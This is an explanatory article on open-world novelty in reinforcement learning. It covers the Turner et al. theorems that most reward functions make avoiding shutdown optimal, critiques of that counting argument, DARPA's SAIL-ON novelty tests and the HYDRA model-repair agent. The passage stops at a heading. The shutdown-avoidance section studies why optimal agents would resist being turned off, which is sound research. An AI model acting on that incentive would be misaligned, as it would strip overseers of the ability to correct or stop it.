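# Open-world novelty in reinforcement learning and agents facing unforeseen states

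## Why a fixed list of states matters to the study of incentives

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program or a robot, acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behavior to collect more of them. Its standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process (MDP), begins with a list of every state the environment can be in and every action the agent can take. Open-world novelty is anything outside that list, such as a kind of door that a warehouse robot's designers never described or a rule that a banking program was never given. Such surprises affect both how well an agent performs and the study of incentives, meaning what an agent has reason to do given its goal and its situation. The best-known mathematical results on whether an agent would have reason to avoid shutdown rely on counting, which requires a complete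 list of the things being counted.

### States, rewards and policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, and a reward function that assigns a number to each such transition (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, *MDPs with Unawareness*, 2010). A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state. A policy is optimal if no other policy does better.

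Suppose a cleaning robot has two states, charged and flat. When charged, it can sweep for a reward of 3 or wait for a reward of 1. Waiting leaves it charged, while sweeping leaves it flat half the time. When flat, it can only recharge, which gives a reward of 0 and returns it to the charged state. Always waiting averages 1 per step. A robot that always sweeps when charged spends two thirds of its steps charged, so it averages 2, and sweeping is optimal. If the reward for sweeping is 1 instead of 3, that average falls to 2/3 and waiting is optimal. Only the reward function differs between the two versions.

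Anyone who has the reward function can do this calculation. Work on the incentives of future agents usually starts without that function, because nobody knows exactly what those agents will pursue. Researchers then ask which actions are optimal under most reward functions.

### A robot that can shut down or go to work

Suppose a robot can either shut down or enter a workshop and settle permanently in job A, job B or job C. It can never act again after shutting down. All four outcomes are permanent, so if the robot maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, only the reward in the end state matters, not what it earns on the way there.

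Suppose the four end states, shutdown and three jobs, are assigned four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, and all 24 possible assignments count equally. Shutdown has the highest reward in six of them. In the other eighteen, a job does, so the optimal policy enters the workshop. Continuing is therefore optimal in 3 of 4 assignments. Adding job D and a fifth reward raises the share to 96 of 120, or 4 of 5, and with *n* jobs it is *n*/(*n* + 1). This result does not assume that the agent wants to survive, only that there are more jobs than shutdown states.

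Swapping rewards gives the same ratio, and this is the argument that generalizes. If an assignment of rewards makes shutdown best, exchanging shutdown's reward with job A's makes job A best. Exchanging it with B's or C's does the same for those jobs. Each assignment that favors shutdown therefore yields three that favor going on, and no two exchanges produce the same assignment.

### The theorem behind the count

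The general result comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, a paper that later authors cite by its publication year, 2021. It holds under three conditions. The MDP must be finite, though its transitions may involve chance. The agent must follow an optimal policy. And the environment must have a certain symmetry: the long-run outcomes on one side of a choice must contain a copy of those on the other side, where a copy means that exchanging the labels of some pairs of states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. (The outcomes in the comparison must also share no states with any remaining outcomes.)

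Under these conditions, permuting any reward function's values among the states in every possible way yields at least as many functions that make it optimal to end up in the larger set as in the smaller one. For the robot, exchanging the labels "shutdown" and "job A" puts a copy of {shutdown} inside {A, B, C}. Turner and colleagues conclude that, for any single state in which an agent can stay forever, average-reward maximizers tend to end up somewhere else. Since a shutdown state has no exit, an agent can end up elsewhere only if it never enters that state. In this sense, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

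The result depends on how patient the agent is. Turner and colleagues also proved a version that holds at any discount rate, but it requires a copy of whole paths, matched step by step. The robot example doesn't meet this requirement because the jobs are one step further away than shutdown. A robot that cares only about its next state compares the workshop entrance with shutdown, and each has the higher reward in half of the assignments.

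*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) strengthens "at least as many" to ratios such as "three times as many". It proves that if *n* different permutations each turn a case for the smaller set into a case for the larger one, and never produce the same case twice, then cases for the larger set outnumber cases for the smaller set by at least *n* to 1. The paper illustrates this with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man, in which the player either dies at once to a ghost or survives to reach a cherry or an apple. Four of the six ways to assign utility to these three outcomes favor survival.

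These statements give every permutation equal weight. Turner and colleagues point out that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice, because designers try to specify good rewards, and that learned policies are rarely optimal. Whether the result applies to trained agents is a separate dispute that belongs with the discussion of the Krakovna-Kramár theorem.

### What the count takes for granted

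A permutation of rewards reassigns rewards among a fixed set of states, so results about most permutations depend on how the modeler specifies that set. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland, which the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem that implied a tendency to avoid shutdown implies that entering Dreamland is optimal for most permutations.

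The robot example shows this. Suppose the analyst who writes down the model records which of five storage bays holds the robot after shutdown. There are now eight end states, five of which are ways of being off, and continuing to operate is best in only 3 of 8 assignments. One may object that no sensible goal distinguishes between storage bays. Thorstad sympathizes with this objection but notes that accepting it means giving up the counting argument, because the number of shutdown states would no longer matter.

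So which side the missing states are on matters as much as how many there are. Overlooking a job understates the share of reward assignments that favor going on, while overlooking distinct shutdown outcomes overstates it. If nobody knows which side the missing states are on, 3 in 4 is neither a lower nor an upper bound. If the list is endless, the share can't be calculated this way because there is no finite total to divide by.

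The need for a list remains outside reinforcement learning. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses decision trees and arbitrary utilities over final outcomes, so it does not assume that goals are sums of rewards over time. It still assumes a finite set of outcomes and treats every permutation of utilities over that set as equally likely. One of its arguments also applies when the list is incomplete. If a surviving agent could still obtain whatever shutdown would bring by doing nothing, then survival offers everything that shutdown offers and perhaps more. A robot that could still shut down from inside the workshop, at no cost, would lose nothing by entering, whatever jobs the list omits. The robot in the example lacks that option, so the argument about it depends entirely on counting the listed outcomes.

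### Closed and open worlds

Machine-learning researchers call the assumption of a complete list the closed-world assumption. *Lifelong and Continual Learning Dialogue Systems* (2022) defines it for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, as the assumption that every category that appears in use also appeared in training. In *Open-world Machine Learning*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) add the assumptions that the environment stays the same and that the model does not change after deployment, and they consider the full set naive for many real applications. In an open world, the agent can meet things its model lacks. In *Challenges evaluation and opportunities for open world learning*, Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues therefore ask that a machine be able to detect, characterize and adapt to changes in the structure of its environment.

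Current AI agents routinely work without a full list of the states they may face. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) ranks office and software tasks by openness, from those that fully specify the relevant objects, rules and people to those in which the agent must find these out as it works. Early research mostly studied fully specified tasks. In one newer banking test, a customer asks the agent to unlock a card. The agent must look up the policy and inspect the card to learn that a security hold forbids unlocking and that it should offer to pass the case to the security team.

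The list can fail in three ways, and they do different damage to a claim about incentives.

A model can include a state that the agent never visited in training. Suppose job C is on everyone's list, but its door stayed locked throughout the robot's training. The count is still 3 of 4, because it concerns optimal policies, which take C's reward into account. The count may not describe the trained robot, which has no experience of C.

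The analyst may also know of a state that the agent does not. If the robot's model contains only shutdown and job A, half of the assignments over those two states favor going on, while the analyst still counts 3 of 4. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe a case in which such a gap reverses a ranking. An agent can go left, to a fork with two end states that are easy to find, or right, to a fork with three. On the right, one end state is easy to find, but each of the other two can be reached only by one particular action out of 10^(10^10). If rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the best of three is worth 3/4 on average and the best of two 2/3. On the analyst's list, the right branch therefore offers more power, meaning a better average prospect across many goals. An agent that has found only the easy states can expect 2/3 on the left and 1/2 on the right,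 so for that agent, keeping options open means going left.

The hardest case is a state that neither of them knows, such as job D, which exists but has occurred to no one. The analyst can still write down 3 of 4, which is correct in the model but wrong for the actual workshop. Nobody can check the symmetry condition for states that nobody has described. Analysts can, however, model how lists grow, for example how likely the next attempt at exploration is to find a new state.

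### Unawareness is not uncertainty

An agent is uncertain when it doesn't know which of the possibilities it has in mind is real, and unaware when it has never conceived of one of the possibilities. Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, describes unawareness as a lack of conception and illustrates it with the sale of a firm worth $100 a share. The owner knows that a lawsuit could lower the price by $20, but not whether it will happen. The buyer has never thought of the lawsuit, but is aware of a possible innovation that would add $20 and that the owner has never thought of. The owner therefore values a share at $80 to $100, and the buyer values it at $100 to $120. More information about the lawsuit would resolve the owner's uncertainty but would not make the owner aware of the innovation.

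Being unaware of a state is different from assigning it probability zero, and Schipper's *Preference-Based Unawareness* (2011) gives a choice-based test that separates the two. Suppose we offer a robot one bet that pays if job D exists and another that pays if it does not. A robot that is certain there is no job D ignores the first bet and values the second. If the robot is unaware of job D, neither bet affects its choices.

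The distinction also causes trouble for the usual mathematics, which represents an agent's ignorance as a set of states it considers possible, all drawn from one master list. *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (2012) recounts a 1998 theorem by the economists Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, which shows that under a few plausible axioms, an agent in such a model is never unaware of anything. Suppose the robot is unaware of job D. It cannot know that it is unaware of job D, since that would require having job D in mind. This is true in every state on the list, and an agent in a standard model knows whatever is true in every state, so the robot knows that it does not know of its unawareness. But an agent that is unaware of job D is also unaware of its unawareness, and an agent that is unaware of something cannot know that it does not know it. The robot would then both know and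 not know the same thing, so it cannot be unaware of job D.

*Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (2016) accepts the theorem but disputes how widely it applies, arguing that some important notions of awareness do not satisfy its assumptions. Many modelers instead use more than one list of states. Schipper's framework has several state spaces with richer and poorer vocabularies, and the richest can serve as the objective description. Halpern and colleagues give the analyst the full set of states and actions and the agent a subset that can grow. To grow, the subset must gain new states or actions. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019) contrasts this with methods that only refine an existing state space and cannot introduce a state or action the learner had not foreseen.

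An agent can also suspect that its list is incomplete without knowing what is missing, as a new video game player may guess that there are more moves to find. Halpern and colleagues build their model around such an agent. Without this suspicion, the agent would keep using the actions it already has. The suspicion gives it a reason to explore, and so possibly a reason to stay in operation that is left out of a count over listed jobs.

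Nine cases follow. The first three are experimental: a test program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency; agents that repair their own models; and ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games without instructions. They come first because they show how working agents cope with a wrong list of states. The other six are formal work on undiscovered actions, models that add states, goals whose states change, options and surprises that nobody can describe, a shutdown choice outside the training data, and the stability of shutdown behavior under small changes. The theory starts with agents that extend their own lists and ends with the results on shutdown, which depend on knowing whose list is incomplete and in what way.

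## DARPA's SAIL-ON program and its tests with hidden changes

SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) was a DARPA program that ran from 2019 to 2023 and paid researchers to build agents able to keep working when their environment changed without warning. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) reports that ten teams designed agents and six built the tests. The designers did not know what the tests would change. Like the analyst in the formal models, the evaluators knew of states that were missing from the agent's list, and these states were missing from the designers' list too.

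### Why the evaluators kept the changes secret

DARPA's call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), criticized studies in which the same people developed a solution and invented the surprises used to test it. A designer who knows that a robot will meet a locked door can build one that is good with locked doors, perhaps without meaning to, and the test is then little evidence of how the robot would handle other surprises. SAIL-ON put a firewall between the developers and the people who designed the surprises. It also tested every agent in several domains, so that tricks suited to one game would not be enough.

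Five of the domains were interactive: Monopoly, the building game Minecraft, the slingshot game Angry Birds, the shooting game ViZDoom, and CartPole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. In the perceptual domains, such as recognizing images or human activities, the agent could only report what it saw. By the end of the program, each agent had to handle eight types of change in three domains, plus a separate domain with military relevance.

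The changes to Monopoly came from a simulator called GNOME. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes the simulator as it stood soon after a public demonstration in late 2020. Monopoly players buy properties and charge each other rent, and the last player who isn't bankrupt wins. Building houses on a property raises its rent steeply, but a player can build only after buying every property of the same color. The two most expensive properties, Boardwalk and Park Place, are both blue. GNOME can recolor Boardwalk lime-green, a color nothing else on the board has. Whoever buys Boardwalk can then build there at once, without owning Park Place. The ordinary game doesn't allow this, and it helps a player win. If GNOME turns both properties lime-green, the board looks just as different, but the game plays as before.

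Another change turns every property green except the two blue ones. The agents in the demonstration could not adapt. When two of them each held one blue property, neither would sell, because each valued the chance of completing the pair. Every player kept collecting $200 per lap, and the game tended to go on forever.

To keep the test changes hidden, Kejriwal and Thomas gave the agent teams a public generator to practice with and withheld the evaluation generator, which had a library of about 45 to 50 changes. Before each evaluation, they checked that the agents ran without crashing. They also relied on good faith, since an agent could in principle detect a change from quirks in the software instead of from the game. Holder and colleagues acknowledge that hidden tests make it hard for peer reviewers to verify results.

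### Eight types of change

DARPA defined novelty as a situation that violates an explicit or implicit assumption about agents, the environment or their interactions. Implicit assumptions matter most here. For example, a chess program may fail on a board with nine columns even if nothing in its code specifies that the board has eight.

The teams sorted such violations into eight types, which they called the novelty hierarchy. Each type covers new classes, attributes and representations of a thing. The final version follows, with chess examples from Holder and colleagues.

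| Type | What is new | Example in chess |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things without goals of their own | The board has more columns |
| Agents | Other entities that pursue goals | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Actions | The behavior of other agents | The opponent takes more time per move |
| Relations | Fixed relationships between entities | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
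| Interactions | Behavior that affects several entities | Capturing an opponent's piece also removes one's own |
| Environment | Features that belong to no particular entity | Every three turns, all pieces move forward one square |
| Goals | The objectives of other agents | A player must capture one piece of each type to win |
| Events | Changes that no agent directly brings about | Captured pieces return after a delay |

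The division into types changed during the program. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) reproduces an earlier version with "rules" in sixth place instead of "environment". The word "hierarchy" no longer fits, since no type contains another or has to be harder than the one before it.

For questions about incentives, the "actions" row is easy to misread because it covers what other agents do. There is no separate row for new actions that become available to the tested agent itself, such as a change that adds an option to the robot's choice.

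### Two theories of what counts as new

Novelty could depend on the agent's experience or on the environment alone. Researchers connected with SAIL-ON developed a formal theory of each kind of novelty.

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, start from experience. They separate the state of the world, the observation that reaches the agent through its sensors, and the agent's internal state. A record outside the agent lists every world state it has met so far. A task-specific function D measures how dissimilar two states are, and a new state *w′* is a world novelty if it is far enough from everything on the record:

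min D(*w*, *w′*) > δ, taken over all recorded states *w*,

where δ is a chosen threshold. An observation novelty passes the same kind of test on what the sensors deliver. An agent novelty is an observation that the agent itself fails to match to any familiar state, or assigns to a state reserved for new things.

The three kinds of novelty do not always occur together, as the robot example shows. Suppose a door to job D opens in the workshop. If a wall hides it from the camera, there is a world novelty but no observation novelty, and Boult and colleagues call the change imperceptible. If the camera shows the door but the robot mistakes it for the door to job A, the novelty is ignored. If a camera fault makes the robot report a door that does not exist, the novelty is faux. The theory also uses regret, which is the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best available action,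 to determine whether a change matters for the task.

Boult and colleagues tested this on CartPole. Their agent simulated a push to the left and a push to the right and chose the one with the better predicted result. They then changed the world but not the agent's simulation. When gravity or the length of the pole changed within reasonable limits, the agent did as well as before, although its simulations were now wrong. A steady horizontal force on the cart hurt performance because it directly affects which way the agent should push, and performance fell further as the force differed more from what the agent assumed. A later paper, *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (2025), generalizes the theory's three spaces into one in which novelty can be measured over time.

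*A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck, 2023) defines a novelty as a sequence of edits that turns one environment into another, regardless of what the agent has experienced. R-transformations edit the environment's dynamics. They can add or remove an action, an event or a type of object, among other changes, and the paper defines 30 of them. T-transformations edit the process that generates scenarios, altering the starting conditions or the way performance is calculated. In one CartPole example, four edits give each agent a budget of 100 units of force. Every push uses some of it up, and an agent can push only if the remaining budget exceeds the force of the push.

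Defining novelty as an edit to the environment makes fair comparison possible because the edit is the same for every agent. Under the theory of Boult and colleagues, two agents with different histories may not face the same novelty even when the same thing happens to both. Molineaux and colleagues point out two gaps in the environment-based approach. Their language cannot describe what an agent is able to observe, so it cannot express a change such as a robot losing its GPS signal. The type that a change belongs to can also depend on how a person chose to write the environment down.

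The edits include new actions for the tested agent. Molineaux and colleagues give the example of an action that lets an agent jump to a nearby cart, and they classify it under interactions because it changes who controls which cart. They exclude new instances of a familiar type from object novelty, so another workshop door of the usual kind would not count, even if it led to job D. But that door would raise the share of reward assignments that favor going on, from 3 in 4 to 4 in 5. A taxonomy based on kinds of change can therefore leave out changes that affect a count of outcomes.

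Boult and colleagues also object on principle that any theory that generates novelties must be incomplete, because a set of worlds and an enumerable set of transformations between them make up a closed world. The same applies to the SAIL-ON tests, which were open only for the agents, since the evaluators had a library of changes. The tests therefore could not include a state that nobody knows of, and neither can any other test that someone has to write.

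### One trial, from start to finish

Before a trial, the agent learns the ordinary version of the task, as does a baseline agent, a strong conventional program with no machinery for handling novelty. Both then work through a series of instances, such as games of Monopoly or levels of Angry Birds, while the evaluators record their performance. At a point unknown to the agent, the evaluators introduce a change that lasts until the end of the trial. In Kejriwal and Thomas's example of a 40-game Monopoly tournament, the first nine games are normal and the change applies from game 10 on. The agent must keep playing, with no break for retraining, and must signal when it is confident that something has changed. The evaluators repeat the trial many times, varying when the change occurs.

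Three metrics, as Holder and colleagues define them, score detection:

- The share of correctly detected trials counts those in which the agent signals a change after it has happened and not before.
- The false-positive rate is the share of trials with at least one false alarm.
- The detection delay is the number of instances that pass between the change and the signal, computed only over correctly detected trials.

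Suppose an agent goes through ten trials. In seven it signals after the change, in two it raises a false alarm before the change, and in one it never signals. Its correct detection rate is 70% and its false-positive rate is 20%. Its detection delay is averaged over only the seven correct detections, so the trial with no signal does not increase it.

The other metrics measure how well the agent reacts to the change, and they are derived from two ratios. Novelty reaction performance is the agent's performance after the change divided by the baseline's performance before it. Performance task improvement is the agent's performance after the change divided by the sum of the agent's and the baseline's performance after the change.

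For example, suppose the baseline wins 80% of its games before the change and 30% afterwards, while the agent wins 60% afterwards. The agent's reaction performance is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75, or three quarters of the baseline's level before the change. Its share of post-change performance is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.30) = 0.67. A share of 0.50 would mean that it did no better than the baseline, which cannot adapt. The evaluators computed reaction performance over all instances after the change and over the first 10% of them. They computed the share over the whole post-change period, the first 10% and the last 10%, to separate a quick reaction from an eventual recovery.

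Neither ratio takes into account the agent's own performance before the change or how the agent reached its result. An agent that won 95% of its games beforehand and 80% afterwards would still get a reaction performance of 1.00 in this example. One that won 60% throughout and never noticed the change would get the same 0.75 as one that collapsed, worked out what had happened and recovered.

### What the program learned

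Holder and colleagues report that an agent's performance after a change did not directly depend on how accurately it detected the change. Some agents were robust without adapting because their methods did not rely on the details that changed. The CartPole agent with the wrong value for gravity is one example.

An early Monopoly evaluation shows that an agent can play well after a change it usually fails to detect. The agent, described in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021), looks one move ahead and estimates the value of the resulting position from rents, dice probabilities, property sets and cash. Each trial had 100 games against three baseline players. Without any change, the agent won 76.5% of its games. With changes to the board that the evaluators had labeled hard, such as moving properties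 or regrouping their colors, it correctly detected the change in only 32% of trials but won 81.6% of games. With hard changes that introduced new classes of things, it detected 48% and won 28.9%, while the best competing agent detected 24% and won 43.2%. The agent may have done well after the board changes because it reads many of the game's current values straight from the board and feeds them into its estimate, so it can use a new layout even if it doesn't report a change.

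In the program's last phase, agents had to describe what was new using a vocabulary agreed with the evaluators. Holder and colleagues found that this ability did not significantly improve adaptation. This is somewhat surprising, since identifying what has changed should show what to repair. Descriptions based on the program's eight types may have been too coarse to guide a repair. Some agents, including HYDRA and Coltrane, instead adapted by revising their internal models in detail.

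Holder and colleagues are judging the program as insiders, since they include Ted Senator, who managed it for DARPA. They don't give the figures behind their lessons. The Monopoly results are consistent with their lessons on detection, but those results come from one agent in one game, before the program ended.

The finding about detection matters for the study of incentives, where it is important to know which states are in the agent's model. If an agent can do well in a changed world without noticing the change, and may also notice the change but fail to cope with it, then its performance alone does not show whether its model contains the new state.

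The program also failed to find a way to predict how hard a change would be. The Monopoly evaluators labeled their changes easy, medium or hard. For changes to the layout and grouping of the board, the win rate of the agent built by Gopalakrishnan and colleagues rose with the labeled difficulty, from 75.0% for easy changes to 78.1% for medium and 81.6% for hard. The best competitor also won most often under the hard changes. Detection fell from 52% for easy changes to 32% for both medium and hard ones, even though the agent won more often under those.

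Doctor and colleagues explain part of the problem by separating complexity from difficulty. Complexity describes a space of possibilities, while difficulty is the challenge that a particular novelty poses within it. Some complexity comes from the environment, and some depends on the agent's goals, plans and skills. They describe an underwater vehicle whose software was developed in a simulator, where every change in perception meant a real change in the world. At sea, many different readings can represent practically the same situation. If the software treats each reading as a new state, it keeps making new plans, and the vehicle may freeze or drift off course. The developers had to group the readings before the existing planner could work. The sea was harder for that vehicle because of an assumption in its software, so measuring the sea alone would not reveal the cause of the difficulty.

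A longer follow-up, *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023), proposes measures of dimensionality, sparsity and diversity and applies them to several domains. Two years later, Holder and colleagues still saw no clear set of variables that determines a task's difficulty. The remaining option is to rate a change after the fact. *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation* (2023) does this for new Monopoly changes by comparing win rates before and after, using a baseline agent trained by reinforcement learning. Such ratings are useful for building tests, but they give no advance warning of a change.

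### People and agents in Angry Birds

One way to find out whether the hidden changes were simply too hard is to give them to people. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) did this with a version of Angry Birds, in which the player must destroy all the pigs in a level with a limited number of birds. It used one change for each of the eight types and applied each to five kinds of physical problem, such as rolling an object down to a target or making one fall on it, for a total of 40 combinations. In every combination, the old solution failed and the player had to work with the change to solve the level.

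The 47 volunteers were between 20 and 35 years old, and none was an experienced player. Each played ten trials of one to four normal levels followed by four changed ones. Of the 11 programs, three followed hand-written rules, seven were learning agents and one shot at random. The programs got 40 trials for each combination, with 40 changed levels per trial. Gamage and colleagues also gave the learning agents an advantage by telling them when the change arrived.

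People correctly detected the change in 96% of trials, usually on the first changed level. Of the four programs that had to detect changes themselves, the best averaged about 45%. The program with the shortest detection delay, which only shoots directly at pigs, also had the lowest detection rate, so its average delay covers only the few trials in which it detected the change.

The next table gives the share of levels passed late in a trial, averaged over the five kinds of problem. "Late" means the last two of four changed levels for people and the last 20 of 40 for programs. The right-hand column uses the best program for each type, so it overstates how well the programs did as a group.

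| Type | Change in the game | People | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | A pig or block has a new color | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Agents | A fan blows objects sideways | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Actions | An existing updraft becomes stronger | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Interactions | Round wooden objects become magnetic | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Relations | The slingshot moves to the other side | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Environment | Gravity points upward | 0.92 | 0.03 |
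| Goals | The updraft now pushes objects down | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Events | A storm follows the loss of the first bird | 0.76 | 0.29 |

Across the eight types, people passed 84% of these levels. The two best programs, both deep reinforcement learners with an added component for adapting to novelty, passed about 44%. The programs beat people on magnetic objects, but only after many more attempts. They were still below the human pass rate after four levels, which was all that people had.

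The two scores are near zero because the adaptive programs aimed with a trajectory planner that came with the game and was made for normal conditions. Moving the slingshot or turning gravity upside down made the planner wrong. The programs could learn which target to choose but could not change the planner, so these scores show the limits of a fixed component more than the limits of reinforcement learning. The 0.03 in upside-down gravity belongs to the program that shot at random and did not use the planner.

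People, too, could sometimes cope with a change without noticing it. When the updraft grew stronger and the task was to hit a target directly, players only had to adjust their aim slightly. Gamage and colleagues found that success in this case did not depend on whether players had detected the change. For some of the subtler changes, players who took longer to notice also tended to do worse, so detection seems to help when the required correction is larger.

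None of the 11 programs was a language model, and the comparison doesn't show how a current system would do. A journal version of the study followed in 2024, and Holder and colleagues, who summarize it, still rated people above the agents tested. They expected large language models to help the field by supplying knowledge and reasoning to be combined with sensor-based adaptation. DARPA's *SAIL-ON* page now lists the program as complete. Tests of language-model agents in unfamiliar games have since come from elsewhere, notably ARC-AGI-3.

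### New options and the set task

Every SAIL-ON metric measures either whether the agent noticed a change or how well it did at the task it already had. A new option affects the score only through its effect on that task. In the recolored Monopoly game, an agent that builds on Boardwalk gets credit if it wins more games. If the evaluators had instead added a room to the board that had no bearing on who wins, agents that won equally often would have received the same score whether they kept going back to the room or ignored it.

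To test claims about incentives, such as the claim that a working agent tends to keep more outcomes within reach, an evaluator would have to add an option that the task does not require and record whether the agent takes it, keeps it available or gives something up for it. The metrics that Holder and colleagues list do not include such a measurement, and neither do the evaluations by Gopalakrishnan and colleagues and by Gamage and colleagues. NovPhy's design rules it out because the player must use each change to pass the level. Such a test seems technically feasible, since GNOME already logs its games and an irrelevant option is no harder to program than a relevant one.

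Survival in these games does not show that an agent avoids shutdown for the sake of what it could do later, because surviving is the task. The Monopoly agent rejects any move that would leave it short of cash, but Gopalakrishnan and colleagues wrote that rule into the agent, and the last solvent player wins. In CartPole, the score is the time the pole stays up. To test why an agent avoids shutdown, researchers would need a task that it can complete equally well whether or not it shuts down afterwards.

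## HYDRA and other agents that detect a change and repair their models

The SAIL-ON scores measured how well an agent played, but not whether its model included the change. HYDRA, one of the agents built for that program, makes this easier to check because its model is a readable set of rules and numbers. When its predictions fail, HYDRA looks for a small edit that would have made the model predict what happened, and plans again with the edited model. The edit records HYDRA's explanation of the change. The possible explanations are limited to the edits that HYDRA's designers provided for.

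### How HYDRA finds a repair

*A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) applies HYDRA to three games. CartPole++ is a version of CartPole in which the cart can move in four directions and the pole must stay up for 200 steps. Science Birds is a research version of Angry Birds. PogoStick is a Minecraft task in which the agent gathers materials, trades with other characters and crafts a pogo stick.

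For each game, the designers write a model in PDDL+, a language for describing planning problems. The model contains actions, which the agent chooses, as well as events and processes, which happen by themselves. In Science Birds, launching a bird is an action, its flight is a process, and its collision with a block is an event. Their effects depend on numbers such as the strength of gravity.

In each episode, meaning one attempt at the game, HYDRA goes through the same cycle:

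1. It turns its observations into a starting state and fills the gaps with assumptions, such as how much damage a pig can take.
2. A planner searches the model for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.
3. HYDRA carries out the plan and records the states that follow.
4. It simulates the same plan in its model and compares the simulated states with the recorded ones.
5. If they differ too much, it repairs the model before planning again.

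The comparison produces an inconsistency score. For *n* recorded states, numbered from 0,

C = (1/*n*) × Σ γ*ⁱ* × (distance between observed state *i* and predicted state *i*),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later states less weight. Small errors in measurement and rounding build up during a simulation, so later states drift apart even if the model is right. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the first three states differ from the prediction by 0, 0.02 and 0.05. The score is (0 + 0.018 + 0.0405)/3 = 0.0195. The threshold in CartPole++ is 0.009, so HYDRA would start a repair. Science Birds is harder to model accurately. There the score counts only pigs that unexpectedly died or survived and errors in the height of a bird's flight, and the threshold is looser.

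HYDRA repairs its model by searching over possible edits. The designers choose which numbers it may change and by what step, for example 1 unit for the cart's mass and 0.1 for the pole's length. The search starts from the unedited model and changes one number by one step at a time. It scores each edited model by simulating the old plan in it and comparing the result with the states HYDRA has already recorded, so it needs no further attempts at the game. It favors edits with low scores and few steps when choosing which to extend, and stops when the score falls below the threshold. A faster version, focused repair, changes only one number per repair, by as many steps as necessary. It relies on the assumption that every change has a single root cause.

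### A cart that becomes ten times heavier

In the main CartPole++ test, the cart's mass rises from 1 to 10 after seven episodes, and nobody tells the agent. HYDRA still plans for a light cart, so its pushes have too little effect and its performance drops to about 40% of the maximum. The inconsistency score rises above the threshold, which starts the search for a repair. The search can change pole length, gravity, push strength and several other parameters. In one repair that Mohan and colleagues report, it added 9 to the cart's mass and changed nothing else, which lowered the inconsistency score to 0.0068.

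With the new mass in its model, HYDRA recovered to nearly perfect performance in as few as six episodes. In some trials it needed several repairs, and each one brought the mass closer to 10. Focused repair took 1.34 seconds on average, compared with 19 seconds for the unrestricted search.

Mohan and colleagues ran ten trials comparing HYDRA with three other agents. One was the same planner without repair, which never recovered. The other two were deep Q-networks (DQNs), reinforcement learners that use a neural network to estimate the long-run reward of each action. Both fell to about 20%. One DQN had stopped learning before the change, and its performance stayed poor. The other kept learning but reached only about 40% after 300 episodes. Since an episode has at most 200 steps, this took up to 60,000 steps, compared with at most 1,200 for HYDRA's six episodes.

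The comparison favors HYDRA because the DQN is a method from 2013 and because Mohan and colleagues chose changes they expected HYDRA to handle. The cart's mass was already on HYDRA's list of numbers it could edit, and the DQN had no such list. Much of HYDRA's advantage therefore comes from its designers correctly guessing what might change.

A repair can also restore performance while being wrong about the cause. When the force of each push quadrupled, HYDRA sometimes made a wrong repair after one episode and corrected it after later ones. Other errors would go undetected because two explanations predict the same motion. In an ideal cart-pole system, for example, doubling the force of a push has the same effect on motion as halving the masses of both the cart and the pole, so an agent could plan perfectly with either explanation. People can see which explanation the agent has adopted by reading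 its model, but other explanations may fit the same evidence.

Some changes need no repair. When gravity rose from 9.81 to 20, HYDRA's performance barely suffered and it did not repair its model. At 40, it attempted one repair in 30% of trials. At 80, the force on the cart and pole was so strong that no repair could help, but HYDRA kept attempting them.

### HYDRA in the other two games

With the collapsing platform, hitting the lower of two pigs brings down blocks that then shield the upper one, so the agent must shoot the upper pig first. HYDRA adapts by moving the first target on its list to the end rather than editing its model.

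| Game and change | Comparison | HYDRA |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole++: the cart is ten times heavier | No recovery without repair; a DQN reaches about 40% after 300 episodes | About 100% after as few as 6 episodes |
| Science Birds: stronger gravity | None | Recovers by episode 28 of 30 |
| Science Birds: a platform collapses | Without reordering, the agent can no longer win | Wins about half of its games |
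| PogoStick: trees yield more logs | None | The average score rises from about 10,000 to 15,000 |

Two of the four results have no comparison with an agent that kept its old model. In PogoStick, the extra logs make the task easier, so the higher score could come from the repair, the logs, or both. The result is still useful because the change gives the agent an opportunity rather than an obstacle. HYDRA detected it after one episode because it was already cutting trees and got more logs than its model predicted.

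### Coltrane edits a program

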